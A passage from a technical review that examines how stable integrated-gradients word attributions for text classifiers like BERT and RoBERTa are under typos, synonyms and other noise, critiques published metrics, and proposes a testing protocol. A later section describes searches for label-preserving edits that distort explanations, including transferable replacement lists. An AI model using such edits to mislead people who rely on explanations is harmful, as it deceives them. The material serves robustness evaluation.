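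Average and worst case should come from the same set of edits. Sereda wrote a demonstration for Quantus, a software library for testing explanations, that measures how much spelling changes alter the attributions of eight film-review sentences. For integrated gradients, the average change is 0.24 and the maximum is 0.19, which is impossible for a single set of edits. The code collects a new set for each measure, which may be the reason. It also leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so its scores are not strictly integrated gradients. (Sereda does warn that it is "not a working example yet".)

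It matters which word is edited. Burger and colleagues object to attacks that alter the top-scoring words, because an explanation should change when the word it is based on changes. Their own search leaves those words unchanged. A typo study would lose realistic cases by excluding edits to those words, but it could report them separately without losing any.

Most studies keep only edits that preserve the label, though the definition used by Marjanović and colleagues doesn't require this. The model's confidence can drop even when the label stays the same. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the label stays negative but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.57. If the scores explain the probability, their total shrinks with it, as it did for "touchnig". Pearson and rank correlations can miss this change, but L2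 distance includes it. A study can require the probability to stay within, say, 0.05 of the original, or report results separately for texts whose confidence stays steady.

### What to compare the number with

A small change in ranking lowers rank correlation much more in a short text than in a long one. Swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers Spearman correlation to 0.5 in a three-word text but only to 0.998 in a twenty-word one. Sinha and colleagues dropped sentences of one or two words for this reason. Even five-word texts are very short, so studies should report results by text length.

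Top-k overlap has the opposite problem, because short texts inflate it. Two unrelated rankings of n words share k/n of their top k on average. For the top five words, that is 50 percent in a ten-word sentence and 2.5 percent in a 200-word review. Sinha and colleagues compare the top half of each text, so an overlap of 0.6 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. They also choose the top half by absolute value, so a word whose score changes from 0.3 to −0.3 can stay in it.

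They also replace negative Spearman correlations with zero, which makes attributions look more stable by hiding the worst cases. For example, two texts with correlations of 0.8 and −0.4 average 0.2, but the average rises to 0.4 when the −0.4 is replaced with zero. They argue that a negative value makes no sense for a difference in ranks and would unfairly lower the average, but a negative correlation means that the order has partly reversed.

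Finally, a method's scores may vary even when the text is not edited. Burger and colleagues ran LIME on unchanged texts with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity ranged from 71.5 to 84 percent, depending on the dataset. They argue that Sinha and colleagues overestimated the effect of edits on LIME by using only 500 samples.

Integrated gradients has no random sampling, so with the model's random components switched off, the same settings give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding errors. The main source of variation to check is the number of steps. Yang and colleagues found that using more steps lowered the share of ranks that changed after an edit, but only by about one percentage point between 50 and 250 steps. To measure this variation directly, one can score the unedited text with m steps and again with 2m, then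 compare the two sets of scores using the same measure as for the edits.

### Two measures from 2026

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Explanation Reliability Index, defined as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original attribution and the attributions after many small, random changes. An attribution that stays the same under all of these changes gets an index of 1.

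The index also covers changes other than edits to the input. One version compares attributions before and after retraining the model. Another adds a feature that duplicates an existing one, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit alongside the same temperature in Celsius, and tests whether the two receive consistent attributions. Others cover shifts in the data and changes over time. A developer who retrains a classifier every month has good reason to measure the effect of retraining as well as the effect of typos.

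The index depends on which distance is used and in what units. Suppose every typo changed the scores of "a touching film" as much as "touchnig" does. With L2 distance, Δ is 0.20 if the scores explain the probability and 1.4 if they explain the logit gap, so the same typo and classifier would give an index of 0.83 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Indices from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same distance and units. Sengupta and colleagues test images, time series and tables but no text, and their stability axiom assumes that the change to the input is numerically small, which is often not true of a typo in embedding space.

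Conti and colleagues measure how much of a single ranking is reliable. They run an attribution method many times on the same input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how much these distributions overlap. Their k-stability is the largest k for which the top k features are all clearly separated from each other. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, their usual threshold of 0.9 requires two average scores to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

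Integrated gradients returns the same scores every time it runs on an unchanged text, so repeated runs would perfectly separate any two words whose scores differ. The repeated runs would be more useful if each one added random typos to the text. Suppose the typos moved each word's score in "a touching film" with a standard deviation of 0.02 around its original value. Two words' scores would then need to differ by about 0.053 to be separated. "Touching" (0.331) and "film" (0.066) differ by more than that, but "film" and "a" (0.033) do not, so k would be 2. A reader could trust the order of the first two words but not the rest. This adaptation is untested, since Conti and colleagues used only tabular data and left text to future work. They also point out that a completely unfaithful method can be perfectly k-stable.

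### A protocol

The following procedure measures how random typos affect integrated gradients scores on one classifier. The field has no agreed standard for the numerical limits, so those used here are sensible starting points.

1. Fix the settings listed earlier for a published attribution, with the logit gap as the target and the sum of the pieces as the word score. Switch off the model's random components.
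2. Choose at least 200 correctly classified texts of ten words or more, and group them by length.
3. Score each text with 100 steps and with 200. Keep doubling until the completeness gap is below 1 percent and the Spearman correlation between the last two runs is at least 0.99. Use the larger number of steps from then on, and record the remaining difference.
4. For each text, make 20 copies with one random character swap each, always inside a word of at least four letters. Use these same copies for both the average and the worst case.
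5. Run the classifier on every copy. Report how often the label changes, then set those copies aside. Mark the remaining copies whose probability moved by more than 0.05.
6. Score the remaining copies, add up the pieces of each word and match the words by position. Leave out the opening and closing markers.
7. Calculate Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top three words, without clipping. Then recalculate both correlations without the edited word, to see how much the others moved.
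8. Report the average and the worst 5 percent for each length group, next to the difference from step 3 and the overlap expected by chance. Give separate results for typos in a top-three word and for the copies marked in step 5.
9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 with the largest piece and with the average as the word score. If the conclusion changes, report all three versions.

Starting from 200 texts, this means scoring at most 4,200 texts, or 840,000 gradient calculations at 200 steps, plus the first run in step 3. If the average Spearman correlation is 0.995 between the two step counts and 0.90 after a typo, the number of steps explains little of the change. If the correlation after a typo is 0.91 when the edited word is left out, most of the change in ranking is among the unedited words.

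## How much do random typos and other noise move the scores?

Random keyboard typos seem to move integrated gradients scores less than most other kinds of noise, at least on BERT and models of similar size. The main evidence comes from Marjanović and colleagues, who damaged texts in seven ways and compared four attribution methods on five models. They present their stability results as radar charts without printed values, so readers can see which method was steadier and which noise did more harm, but not how far the scores moved. The printed figures for misspellings come from a harsher test, in which researchers misspelt the highest-scoring word.

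### Seven kinds of noise on five models

Three of the models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, have 110 to 125 million parameters and use the words on both sides of each token. The other two, GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M, have about 350 million and use only the words before it. Marjanović and colleagues trained each model on three tasks. They needed test texts in which people had marked the important words, but had very few for SST-2.

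| Dataset | Task | Marked test texts | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film-review sentences | 62 | 91 to 96% |
| SemEval 2013 | Positive or negative tweets | 1,659 | 91 to 94% |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 1,142 | 66 to 70% |

The next table shows what each kind of noise does to "intelligent" in "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre".

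| Noise | Name in the study | "Intelligent" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | charinsert | intDelligent |
| Character replacement | charswap | intellhgent |
| Keyboard typo | butterfingers | intelligegt |
| Digits and symbols that look like letters | l33t | 1n7311193n7 |
| Synonym | synonym | sound |
| Mask | token-MASK | the mask token |
| Unknown | token-UNK | the token for text outside the vocabulary |

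None of these exchanges two adjacent letters, so the study has no results for true character swaps such as "touchnig".

The researchers added noise to 5, 10, 25, 50, 70, 80, 90 or 95 percent of the words. In different versions, they picked words at random, started with the words that people had marked, or started with the words that the gradient ranked highest.

The synonym noise mixes easy and hard changes. The program looks words up in two databases, but it also turns "a" into "that", one person's name into another's, or a comma into a question mark. Some words have no replacement. The paper states that only about 16.2 percent of the words in the SST-2 test sentences could change, then describes "these" as mostly rare words and slang, which sounds more like the words that could not. If only 16.2 percent could change, a text with 50 percent synonym noise contains far fewer damaged words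 than one with 50 percent masking, and the two are not comparable at high levels.

### Which scores held steady

Marjanović and colleagues measure stability as the average Pearson correlation between a text's word scores with no noise and with 5 percent noise. Besides integrated gradients, they tested gradient times input, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the resulting gradients. Guided backpropagation ignores negative values as it works back through the network.

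| Model | Most stable method | Noise that moved the scores most |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Integrated gradients | l33t |
| RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | Unknown token, l33t |
| ELECTRA | Integrated gradients | Mask token |
| GPT-2 medium | SmoothGrad | Unknown token, l33t |
| OPT-350M | SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation | l33t |

(For OPT, guided backpropagation ranks first in the main text, but SmoothGrad usually ranks first in the appendix.) Integrated gradients shared the pattern in the last column with gradient times input and guided backpropagation. On BERT, keyboard typos and synonyms moved the scores least.

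L33t spelling does more harm than a keyboard typo, probably because a typo leaves most of the word intact. The pieces of a mistyped word may still resemble the original, whereas "1n7311193n7" contains almost no familiar pieces. Masking "intelligent" removes the word and the evidence it provided, so the attribution should change. Masking is therefore useful as an upper comparison for how far the scores can move, but it is not a small edit like a typo.

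The types of noise that moved the scores most also tended to lower accuracy most. Scores were also less stable on HateXplain, where the models made more mistakes. The researchers take this as a sign that unstable scores can indicate an unstable model, which a later section examines.

At 50 percent noise, the order of the noise types stayed much the same and the correlations were generally lower. The exceptions were SmoothGrad on GPT-2 and OPT, and guided backpropagation on OPT, which remained quite stable even with half the words damaged. This stability is not a strength, because their scores agreed poorly with human-marked words even on clean text. On GPT-2 and OPT, SmoothGrad's agreement with those words also hardly changed as the noise increased. Because these methods barely respond to damage to half the words, they resemble the fixed list of word scores from the first section.

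Marjanović and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients suits smaller language models and that other gradient methods become more stable as models grow. But their comparison doesn't isolate size, because GPT-2 and OPT, which are about three times as large as the other models, also process text only from left to right. *Jacobian Scopes* found that integrated gradients can give too much weight to the first few tokens in such models. Including a small left-to-right model or a large BERT would have helped to separate the effect of size from that of direction.

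### Why 5 percent noise often means no noise

A short text stays unedited until the noise level amounts to at least one whole word. At 5 percent, a text needs at least 20 words for one to be edited. The example about the artful film has only 13, so it would not change at the level where the study measures stability.

If the average includes texts too short to edit, it makes the scores look more stable than they are. Integrated gradients returns the same scores for the same text, so each unedited sentence contributes a correlation of exactly 1. If half the sentences were too short to edit and the other half had an average correlation of 0.6, the overall average would be 0.8. The appendix explains the rule for short texts but doesn't mention leaving them out of the average.

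This could also favour integrated gradients over SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad uses random noise, so its scores for an unedited sentence can differ between runs unless the program reuses the same random numbers. Its correlation would then be below 1 even without any edits. SmoothGrad's randomness might explain some of integrated gradients' lead on the three smaller models, but it can't explain the lead over gradient times input, which uses no random noise.

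The 62 sentences in SST-2 are too few to detect small differences. If the correlations for single sentences had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would be uncertain by about ±0.07, compared with ±0.014 for the 1,659 tweets. The broad ranking of methods doesn't depend on the SST-2 sentences, since the researchers report similar patterns on all three datasets.

The paper omits two settings that a published attribution should include. It calls the baseline "neutral" without naming it, and it doesn't give the number of steps. The choice of baseline made a large difference in Enguehard's tests, so it might well affect stability too. The mask token would be an especially awkward baseline, because a masked word would then start and end its path at nearly the same vector, and its score would be close to zero for that reason alone.

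### Does the damaged word gain or lose score?

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and method tends to give higher scores to damaged words such as "intelligegt". They calculated the correlation between the scores in a damaged text and a list marking which words were damaged, and every correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3. SmoothGrad gave slightly lower scores to l33t words and unknown tokens on most models.

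This test compares the damaged words with the other words in the same text, not with their own earlier scores. In the toy example "a touchnig film", the typo lowered the word's score by 60 percent, but the correlation between score and damage is still 0.86 because "touchnig" scores higher than "a" and "film". A correlation near zero in the study therefore rules out a general tendency to highlight damaged words, but it can't show whether the damage lowered their scores.

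Agreement with human-marked words is a better indicator. The researchers measure it with mean average precision. They rank the words of a text by score and, at each human-marked word, calculate the share of words up to and including that word that are marked. The average of these shares is the text's result. If people marked two words and they rank first and second, the result is 1. If they rank first and fourth, it is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and if they rank second and fifth, it is (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45.

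Agreement generally fell as the noise increased, though less regularly than accuracy did. It fell most when the researchers damaged the human-marked words first. The measure tracks the ranks of those same words, so they must generally have dropped in the ranking once damaged, which fits the toy example. But the result averages over all seven kinds of noise, including masks, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary typo contributes.

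The study doesn't track what happens to the lost credit. As with "touchnig", some may go to other words and some may disappear because the total shrinks.

The choice of words to damage mattered most when there was little noise. Damaging words with large gradients did more harm than damaging random words at the 5 percent level, but the gap began to close by 10 percent. Once all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were damaged, further noise had little effect on the models' outputs until almost nothing was left undamaged. So a typo in "the" will usually matter much less than one in "beautiful", as expected for a task about opinions.

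Agreement fell most steeply for integrated gradients, and for all methods on BERT. This is compatible with the high stability of integrated gradients, because stability compares a clean text with one that has a word or two damaged, while agreement was tracked up to 95 percent noise. At that level, little is left for a good attribution to highlight, so we would hope to see a steep fall if the scores depend on the text.

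### The model's confidence is a poor guide

A user can't see what the scores would have been without a typo, but can see how confident the classifier is. If the scores became less sensible whenever confidence dropped, low confidence could serve as a warning. Marjanović and colleagues tested this with two measures of uncertainty. They calculated predictive uncertainty from the output probabilities, and it is highest when these are evenly split. They estimated epistemic uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

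They then correlated each measure with agreement between the highlights and the human-marked words, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. For integrated gradients, with the damaged texts included, the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and agreement ranged across the five models from −0.27 to −0.09 on SST-2, from 0.13 to 0.16 on the tweets, and from 0.26 to 0.45 on HateXplain. On the last two datasets, a model's highlights tended to match the human-marked words slightly better when the model was less certain.

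The researchers suggest that training on messy text from social media teaches a model to find the important words even when its confidence is low. That may be right, but SST-2, the only clean dataset of the three, also differs from HateXplain in task and difficulty. They also considered whether the noise might produce the positive correlation on HateXplain, because l33t spelling and unknown tokens made most of the models there more confident while making their highlights worse. This can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation was already positive before they added any noise.

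(The results for OPT need some caution. In the table of these correlations, guided backpropagation and gradient times input have identical values for OPT to three decimal places on every dataset, and so do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Different methods would hardly agree so exactly, especially when the radar charts rank their stability differently.)

The models became much less accurate on heavily damaged SST-2 sentences, but their uncertainty did not rise to match. L33t spelling sharply reduced BERT's accuracy but barely raised its uncertainty, and RoBERTa was particularly overconfident. A high predicted probability is therefore weak evidence that a typo hasn't changed the prediction or the token scores.

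### A typo in the most important word

The results differ when the typo is in the word the explanation depends on most. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) applied integrated gradients to a RoBERTa classifier on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2. They misspelt the highest-scoring word, using a collection of real misspellings where possible and a keyboard typo otherwise, such as "astoumding" for "astounding". A search could then edit more words, so the average was 1.8 misspelt words per sentence.

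They compared the scores using cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without first subtracting the average score. The similarity was around 0.4 for most sentences and below 0.6 for about 770 of the 872, although the predicted label changed for only 4.3 percent. By contrast, deleting the single lowest-scoring word changed the scores enough to count as a success in only 7 percent of sentences.

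Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the misspelt word's score spreads to other words, but their measure doesn't establish that. Suppose a ten-word sentence has one word that scores 0.8 and nine that score 0.1 each. If a typo reduces the first word's score to 0 and leaves the other nine unchanged, cosine similarity falls to 0.35. A result around 0.4 is therefore possible even if the unedited words' scores don't change. Leaving the edited word out of the comparison would have separated the two effects.

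The way they combined word pieces may also contribute. When they chose words to delete, they averaged the scores of each word's pieces. If they did the same after a misspelling, the averaging alone would lower the score of a word that the typo split into pieces, as it did for "touchnig".

These large changes are compatible with the finding that keyboard typos do relatively little harm. A random typo in a 20-word sentence has only a 5 percent chance of hitting the top word. Suppose similarity is 0.4 when it does and 0.95 when it hits any other word. The average is then about 0.92, which looks reassuring, yet one typo in 20 would badly distort the explanation. For a user who sees a single explanation, an average that conceals this kind of case isn't very informative. (The next section covers searches for the most damaging edits.)

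### Paraphrases in a 2026 study

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in SST-2 and in IMDb, a set of full-length film reviews, giving each word a 20 percent chance of replacement. They used SHAP rather than integrated gradients. SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking different groups of words and recording how the output changes.

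The Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the scores of pairs of texts with the same label. It fell after paraphrasing for all three models. The table gives the results for the test sets.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Paraphrased | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 14% |
| BERT | IMDb | 0.1493 | 0.1342 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 10% |
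| RoBERTa | IMDb | 0.1893 | 0.1698 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 23% |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | 0.0117 | 0.0099 | 15% |

For BERT on SST-2, the researchers report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021, 200 samples). They also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing than those of the other two models. DistilBERT's scores fall the least in absolute terms because they start close to zero, but they fall the most in relative terms.

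A bigger problem is that the similarity score never compares a review with its own paraphrase. It compares positive reviews with each other, then paraphrased positive reviews with each other. Different reviews have different words in different places, so values near 0.1 are unsurprising and don't mean that the explanations are unstable. The score can also miss a large change. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every word's score in every review, the similarity between any two reviews would stay the same, because both lists would have flipped.

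SHAP adds some variation of its own. Sakib and colleagues allowed 100 runs of the model per text, but a 25-word sentence has more than 33 million possible groups of words to mask, so SHAP can test only a small fraction of them. They acknowledge that their score includes noise from the attribution method.

The synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists several senses of a word. Atmakuri and colleagues tried the same source and abandoned it after it turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". Broken sentences like this probably account for some of the measured change. The SHAP study suggests that replacing a fifth of the words alters SHAP scores in some systematic way, but it doesn't measure how much the explanation of a single text changes, and it can't substitute for a test of integrated gradients.

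### Larger language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested integrated gradients under typos on a larger language model used as a classifier. Marjanović and colleagues left out models with more than a billion parameters because gradient-based explanations for them required too much computation. The newest work on the stability of integrated gradients, by Myana and colleagues, tests only image classifiers.

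The nearest case is *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with integrated gradients on GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. These models were generating text, not assigning classes, and the stability tests used rephrased sentences and different generation settings instead of typos.

In another test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, then checked which passage got the credit for the first word of the model's answer. Integrated gradients had a negative result on all four models, from −0.28 to −0.41, meaning that it gave more credit to the irrelevant story. The size of these numbers is hard to interpret, because the paper reports results of up to 5.10 for its own method, but defines the scores as non-negative and adding up to 1, which would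 make a result above 1 impossible. If the scores favor the wrong passage even on clean text, their stability under typos matters less.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports a test of a different attribution method on three large models, which added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. If the sets were the same size, about 76 percent of the important tokens stayed the same for the OpenAI model and just over 60 percent for the other two. Ten prompts are very few, and an extra token at the end is not a typo, but the result gives no reason to assume that attributions are stable in large models.

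Larger models may handle typos better. The advantage that Tsuji and colleagues found for larger models with one typo persisted when they damaged up to 16 tokens per text, though all the models lost some accuracy. If a larger model recovers the intended word early in its calculations, the later layers would receive nearly the same information as before, and the scores of the other words might change less. But if it uses neighbouring words to recover the intended one, their scores could still shift, as suggested earlier for "film".

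A small test would be practical even on a model with 8 billion parameters. The compute needed for one gradient calculation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so such a model needs about 73 times as much as BERT for the same text. The protocol in the previous section needs up to 840,000 calculations at 200 steps. A test with 50 texts, five typo copies of each and 50 steps (if those proved enough) would need 15,000. Running this smaller test on the larger model would take about a third more compute than running the full protocol on BERT.

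## How far can a deliberately chosen edit move the scores?

Replacing one well-chosen word in a sentence from a film review lowers the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores to about 0.7 on average. In longer reviews, one replacement lowers it to about 0.9. Some published examples have correlations close to zero, usually after several replacements and with a different measure. These results date from 2021 and 2022 and describe an earlier generation of classifiers, with at most about 125 million parameters.

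### What a worst-case test looks for

A worst-case test searches for the edit that changes the attribution most while preserving the label and roughly preserving the meaning. This test is especially useful to anyone who suspects a text's writer of trying to mislead them. Sinha and colleagues warn that such a writer could draw attention away from the relevant words, and that this would be hard to detect because the label doesn't change.

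There are too many possible edits to try them all. With 15 possible replacements per word, there are about 245 million ways to replace four words in a 20-word sentence. The searches therefore change one word at a time and build on the best edit so far, so they can miss edits that would move the scores further.

The broadest of these studies is *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022). The table compares it with four others, all of which require the label to stay the same.

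| Study | Models | Replacements | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | DistilBERT, RoBERTa, BERT | Synonyms | Same part of speech, similar sentence embedding, at most 50% of words |
| Ivankay and colleagues, first study | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and three older kinds of network | Synonyms | Same part of speech, at most 40% of words |
| Ivankay and colleagues, follow-up | The same six | Words that a language model suggests for the context | At most 40% of words |
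| Yang and colleagues | BERT and an older network, BiLSTM | Words with the same basic units of meaning | One to three words in the main test |
| Atmakuri and colleagues | RoBERTa | Misspellings, synonyms, other forms of the word, deletions | About 30% of words |

### One replaced word

Yang and colleagues fixed the number of replaced words, which makes their results the easiest to interpret. They used 500 correctly classified texts from SST-2 and 500 from IMDb, each 10 to 100 words long. They chose replacements using a database that breaks words into units of meaning. For example, "writer" consists of "human", "compile" and "literature", so "poet" and "author" can replace it. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for BERT.

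| Method | SST-2, one word | SST-2, three words | IMDb, one word | IMDb, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Deleting each word in turn | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The search ran separately for each method, so each was tested on the edits that most reduced its stability. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that perturb the text are more stable than those that use gradients. Their results don't quite support this, since integrated gradients uses gradients and is more stable in every column than deletion, which perturbs the text. LIME is more stable than integrated gradients, but only by 0.01 on IMDb.

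Text length could explain much of the gap between SST-2 and IMDb. Suppose the replaced word falls from first place to last and all the others keep their order, each moving up one place. With n words, the Spearman correlation is then

1 − 6/(n + 1)

This gives 0.71 for 20 words and 0.91 for 65, the same as the two averages for integrated gradients. So those averages alone can't show whether any unedited word moved relative to the others.

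On SST-2, an average of 3.45 of the top five words stayed in the top five after the edit. If only the replaced word had moved, at most one word could have left the top five, and the overlap would never be below four, so unedited words must have changed places too. The average on IMDb was 4.07, which doesn't show whether unedited words moved there.

### A larger share of the words

Sinha and colleagues used 500 texts each from SST-2, IMDb and AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, and grouped their results by the share of words replaced. They report that rank correlation dropped by over 20 percent, from a perfect correlation of 1, when the search replaced fewer than 10 percent of the words. The table gives their comparison between random replacements and the search that maximised L2 distance, for integrated gradients.

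| Dataset | Model | Random, under 10% of words | Searched, under 10% | Searched, 40 to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| IMDb | DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

(The next section covers their third model, a BERT trained to resist attacks.) The random replacements account for more than half of the drop in every row. The search lowers the correlation by a further 0.15 to 0.17 on SST-2 but by only 0.02 to 0.05 on IMDb. The random candidates apparently come from the same list as the searched ones, which starts with the words whose deletion affects the prediction most. "Random" is therefore a little misleading, and a typo in a random place would probably lower the correlation less.

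Yang and colleagues tried the reverse on SST-2, picking the word at random but still looking for its most damaging replacement. The correlation for integrated gradients was 0.80 instead of 0.71. Much of the instability doesn't seem to depend on a clever search. Someone who didn't mean to deceive could have a similar effect by choosing an unlucky synonym.

### Edits that work on other models

In their first study, Ivankay and colleagues tested six architectures on five datasets, ranging from short film reviews to news articles averaging 919 words. They attacked integrated gradients, plain gradients and attention weights (the weights a network uses to mix information between tokens). For every dataset, model and method, the search lowered the correlation significantly more than random synonyms in random places. The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of which word to replace.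 For integrated gradients, no architecture was clearly more stable than the rest.

They then tested edits found with one model and attribution method on others. These transferred edits changed the scores less than edits found by direct search, but more than random edits. With about 10 percent of the words replaced, some transferred edits lowered the average Pearson correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random edits did. So an attacker may not need access to the classifier that produces the explanation.

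The attacker may not need to run a search for each text. Ivankay and colleagues collected the most common replacements from half of their test data and applied them as a fixed list to the other half. The list replaces "movie" with "cinematographic", "good" with "decent" and "reuters" with "goldman". It lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did.

The transfer results fit two readings. All these classifiers may share a weakness that makes their explanations unstable. A more mundane possibility is that replacing "movie" with "cinematographic" breaks almost any sentence, and different classifiers react to broken sentences in similar ways.

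In the follow-up, Ivankay and colleagues criticise their first method because its replacements are out of context and easy to detect. The new search uses a language model to choose replacements that suit the sentence. For example, the old search changed the start of an American football headline from "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", with a Pearson correlation of 0.22 between the token scores before and after the edit. The new search produced "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", with a correlation of 0.02.

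The more fluent edits also changed the attributions more on average. The measure k, which is the change in the attribution divided by the size of the edit, rose by 30 to 50 percent for most combinations of model, method and dataset when edit size was measured with sentence embeddings, and by 50 to 150 percent when it was measured with perplexity. Part of the increase comes from dividing by smaller edit sizes, but the lower correlations show that the first search had not found the worst case.

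### Chosen misspellings

Misspellings disturbed more explanations than any other edit that Atmakuri and colleagues tested on RoBERTa. They counted an attack as successful if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the scores before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

| Edit | Successful attacks | Average words changed | Label changed | Meaning changed, by automatic check |
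|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Other form of the word | 39.5% | 2.0 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 3.0 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The comparison with deletion is unfair because misspelling started with the highest-scoring word and deletion with the lowest. Misspelling an important word may well do no more damage than deleting it. The search also stopped once the similarity fell below the threshold, so the success rates don't show how far the scores could have moved.

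The automatic check, which used sentence embeddings, flagged misspellings most often, but a human reader would probably disagree. In one example, "shoot-'em-up scenes" becomes "shoot-'em-jp seens", which looks careless but is still recognisable. Misspellings are a better test than synonyms in one respect, because a reader can usually tell which word the writer meant.

### How "very fragile" fits with 0.91

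Ivankay and colleagues call explanations in text classifiers "very fragile", while Yang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.91 on IMDb. The number of edits explains part of the difference. Replacing under 10 percent of the words means one replacement in a 20-word sentence but up to 19 in a 200-word review. On SST-2, where sentences are short, Sinha and colleagues' correlation of 0.65 for DistilBERT is close to Yang and colleagues' 0.71 for BERT. IMDb reviews are longer and allow more replacements, so it isn't surprising that DistilBERT's correlation there was 0.69 rather than 0.91.

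The searches also had different targets. Yang and colleagues looked for edits that changed as many ranks as possible or removed as many words as possible from the top five. Moving a word by one place counts as much towards the first target as moving it by fifty. A search for edits that lowered the Spearman correlation itself would probably have found values below 0.91.

The choice of correlation measure matters at least as much. Suppose one word in a 21-word text scores 0.8 and the other twenty have scores spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. If an edit lowers the top word's score to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores is 0.93, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.33. Ivankay and colleagues, whose search targeted Pearson correlation, would count this as a severe change, though it would look minor in Yang and colleagues' Spearman figures.

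"Very fragile" seems fair for short texts and for texts with many replacements. For one replacement in a review of 50 or 100 words, it overstates how much the whole ranking changes, although the most important word can still drop from first place. That drop might reasonably be all that matters to someone who only looks at the brightest highlight.

### Did anything relevant change?

An attribution is unstable only if it changes when nothing relevant has changed, and several published examples don't meet this condition. In the first study by Ivankay and colleagues, a news item begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location". The search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The classifier's confidence in the category "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the attributions before and after the edit was −0.07. The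 edited item is about a different politician, and the classifier could have learned different things about the two names, in which case a faithful attribution should change.

Synonym searches can also produce nonsense. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" ends in "a beautifull and often afflicted rook" after three replacements. DistilBERT still labels it positive, but its confidence falls from 1.00 to 0.72. Sinha and colleagues limited how far the sentence embedding could move, but evidently not tightly enough to exclude this example.

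The earlier example of "a sometimes tedious film", where confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, looks less clear once the intermediate steps are included:

| Sentence | Confidence | Shift in the centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

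Most of the shift came with the first replacement, when confidence had barely changed. The fall in confidence therefore can't explain most of the change in the attribution. (The centre of mass is an erratic measure, so one example doesn't prove much either way.)

The RoBERTa results are better evidence against the confidence objection. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 on all three datasets with up to four words replaced, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.97 to 0.82 on SST-2. Yet when the search replaced under 10 percent of the words in SST-2, it lowered the two models' rank correlations by about the same amount. The logits can still change while the probability stays near 1, though. The gap between them is 5.5 at a probability of 0.996 and 9.2 at 0.9999, even though both probabilities round to 1.00.

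A search that maximises L2 distance may favour edits that lower confidence. Suppose the scores sum to the predicted probability minus the baseline probability of 0.5. If an edit lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.57, the sum falls from 0.48 to 0.07. If every score shrank in proportion, the ranking would stay the same, but the L2 distance between the old and new scores would be 85 percent of the original scores' L2 norm. The search might therefore pass over an edit that changed the ranking more.

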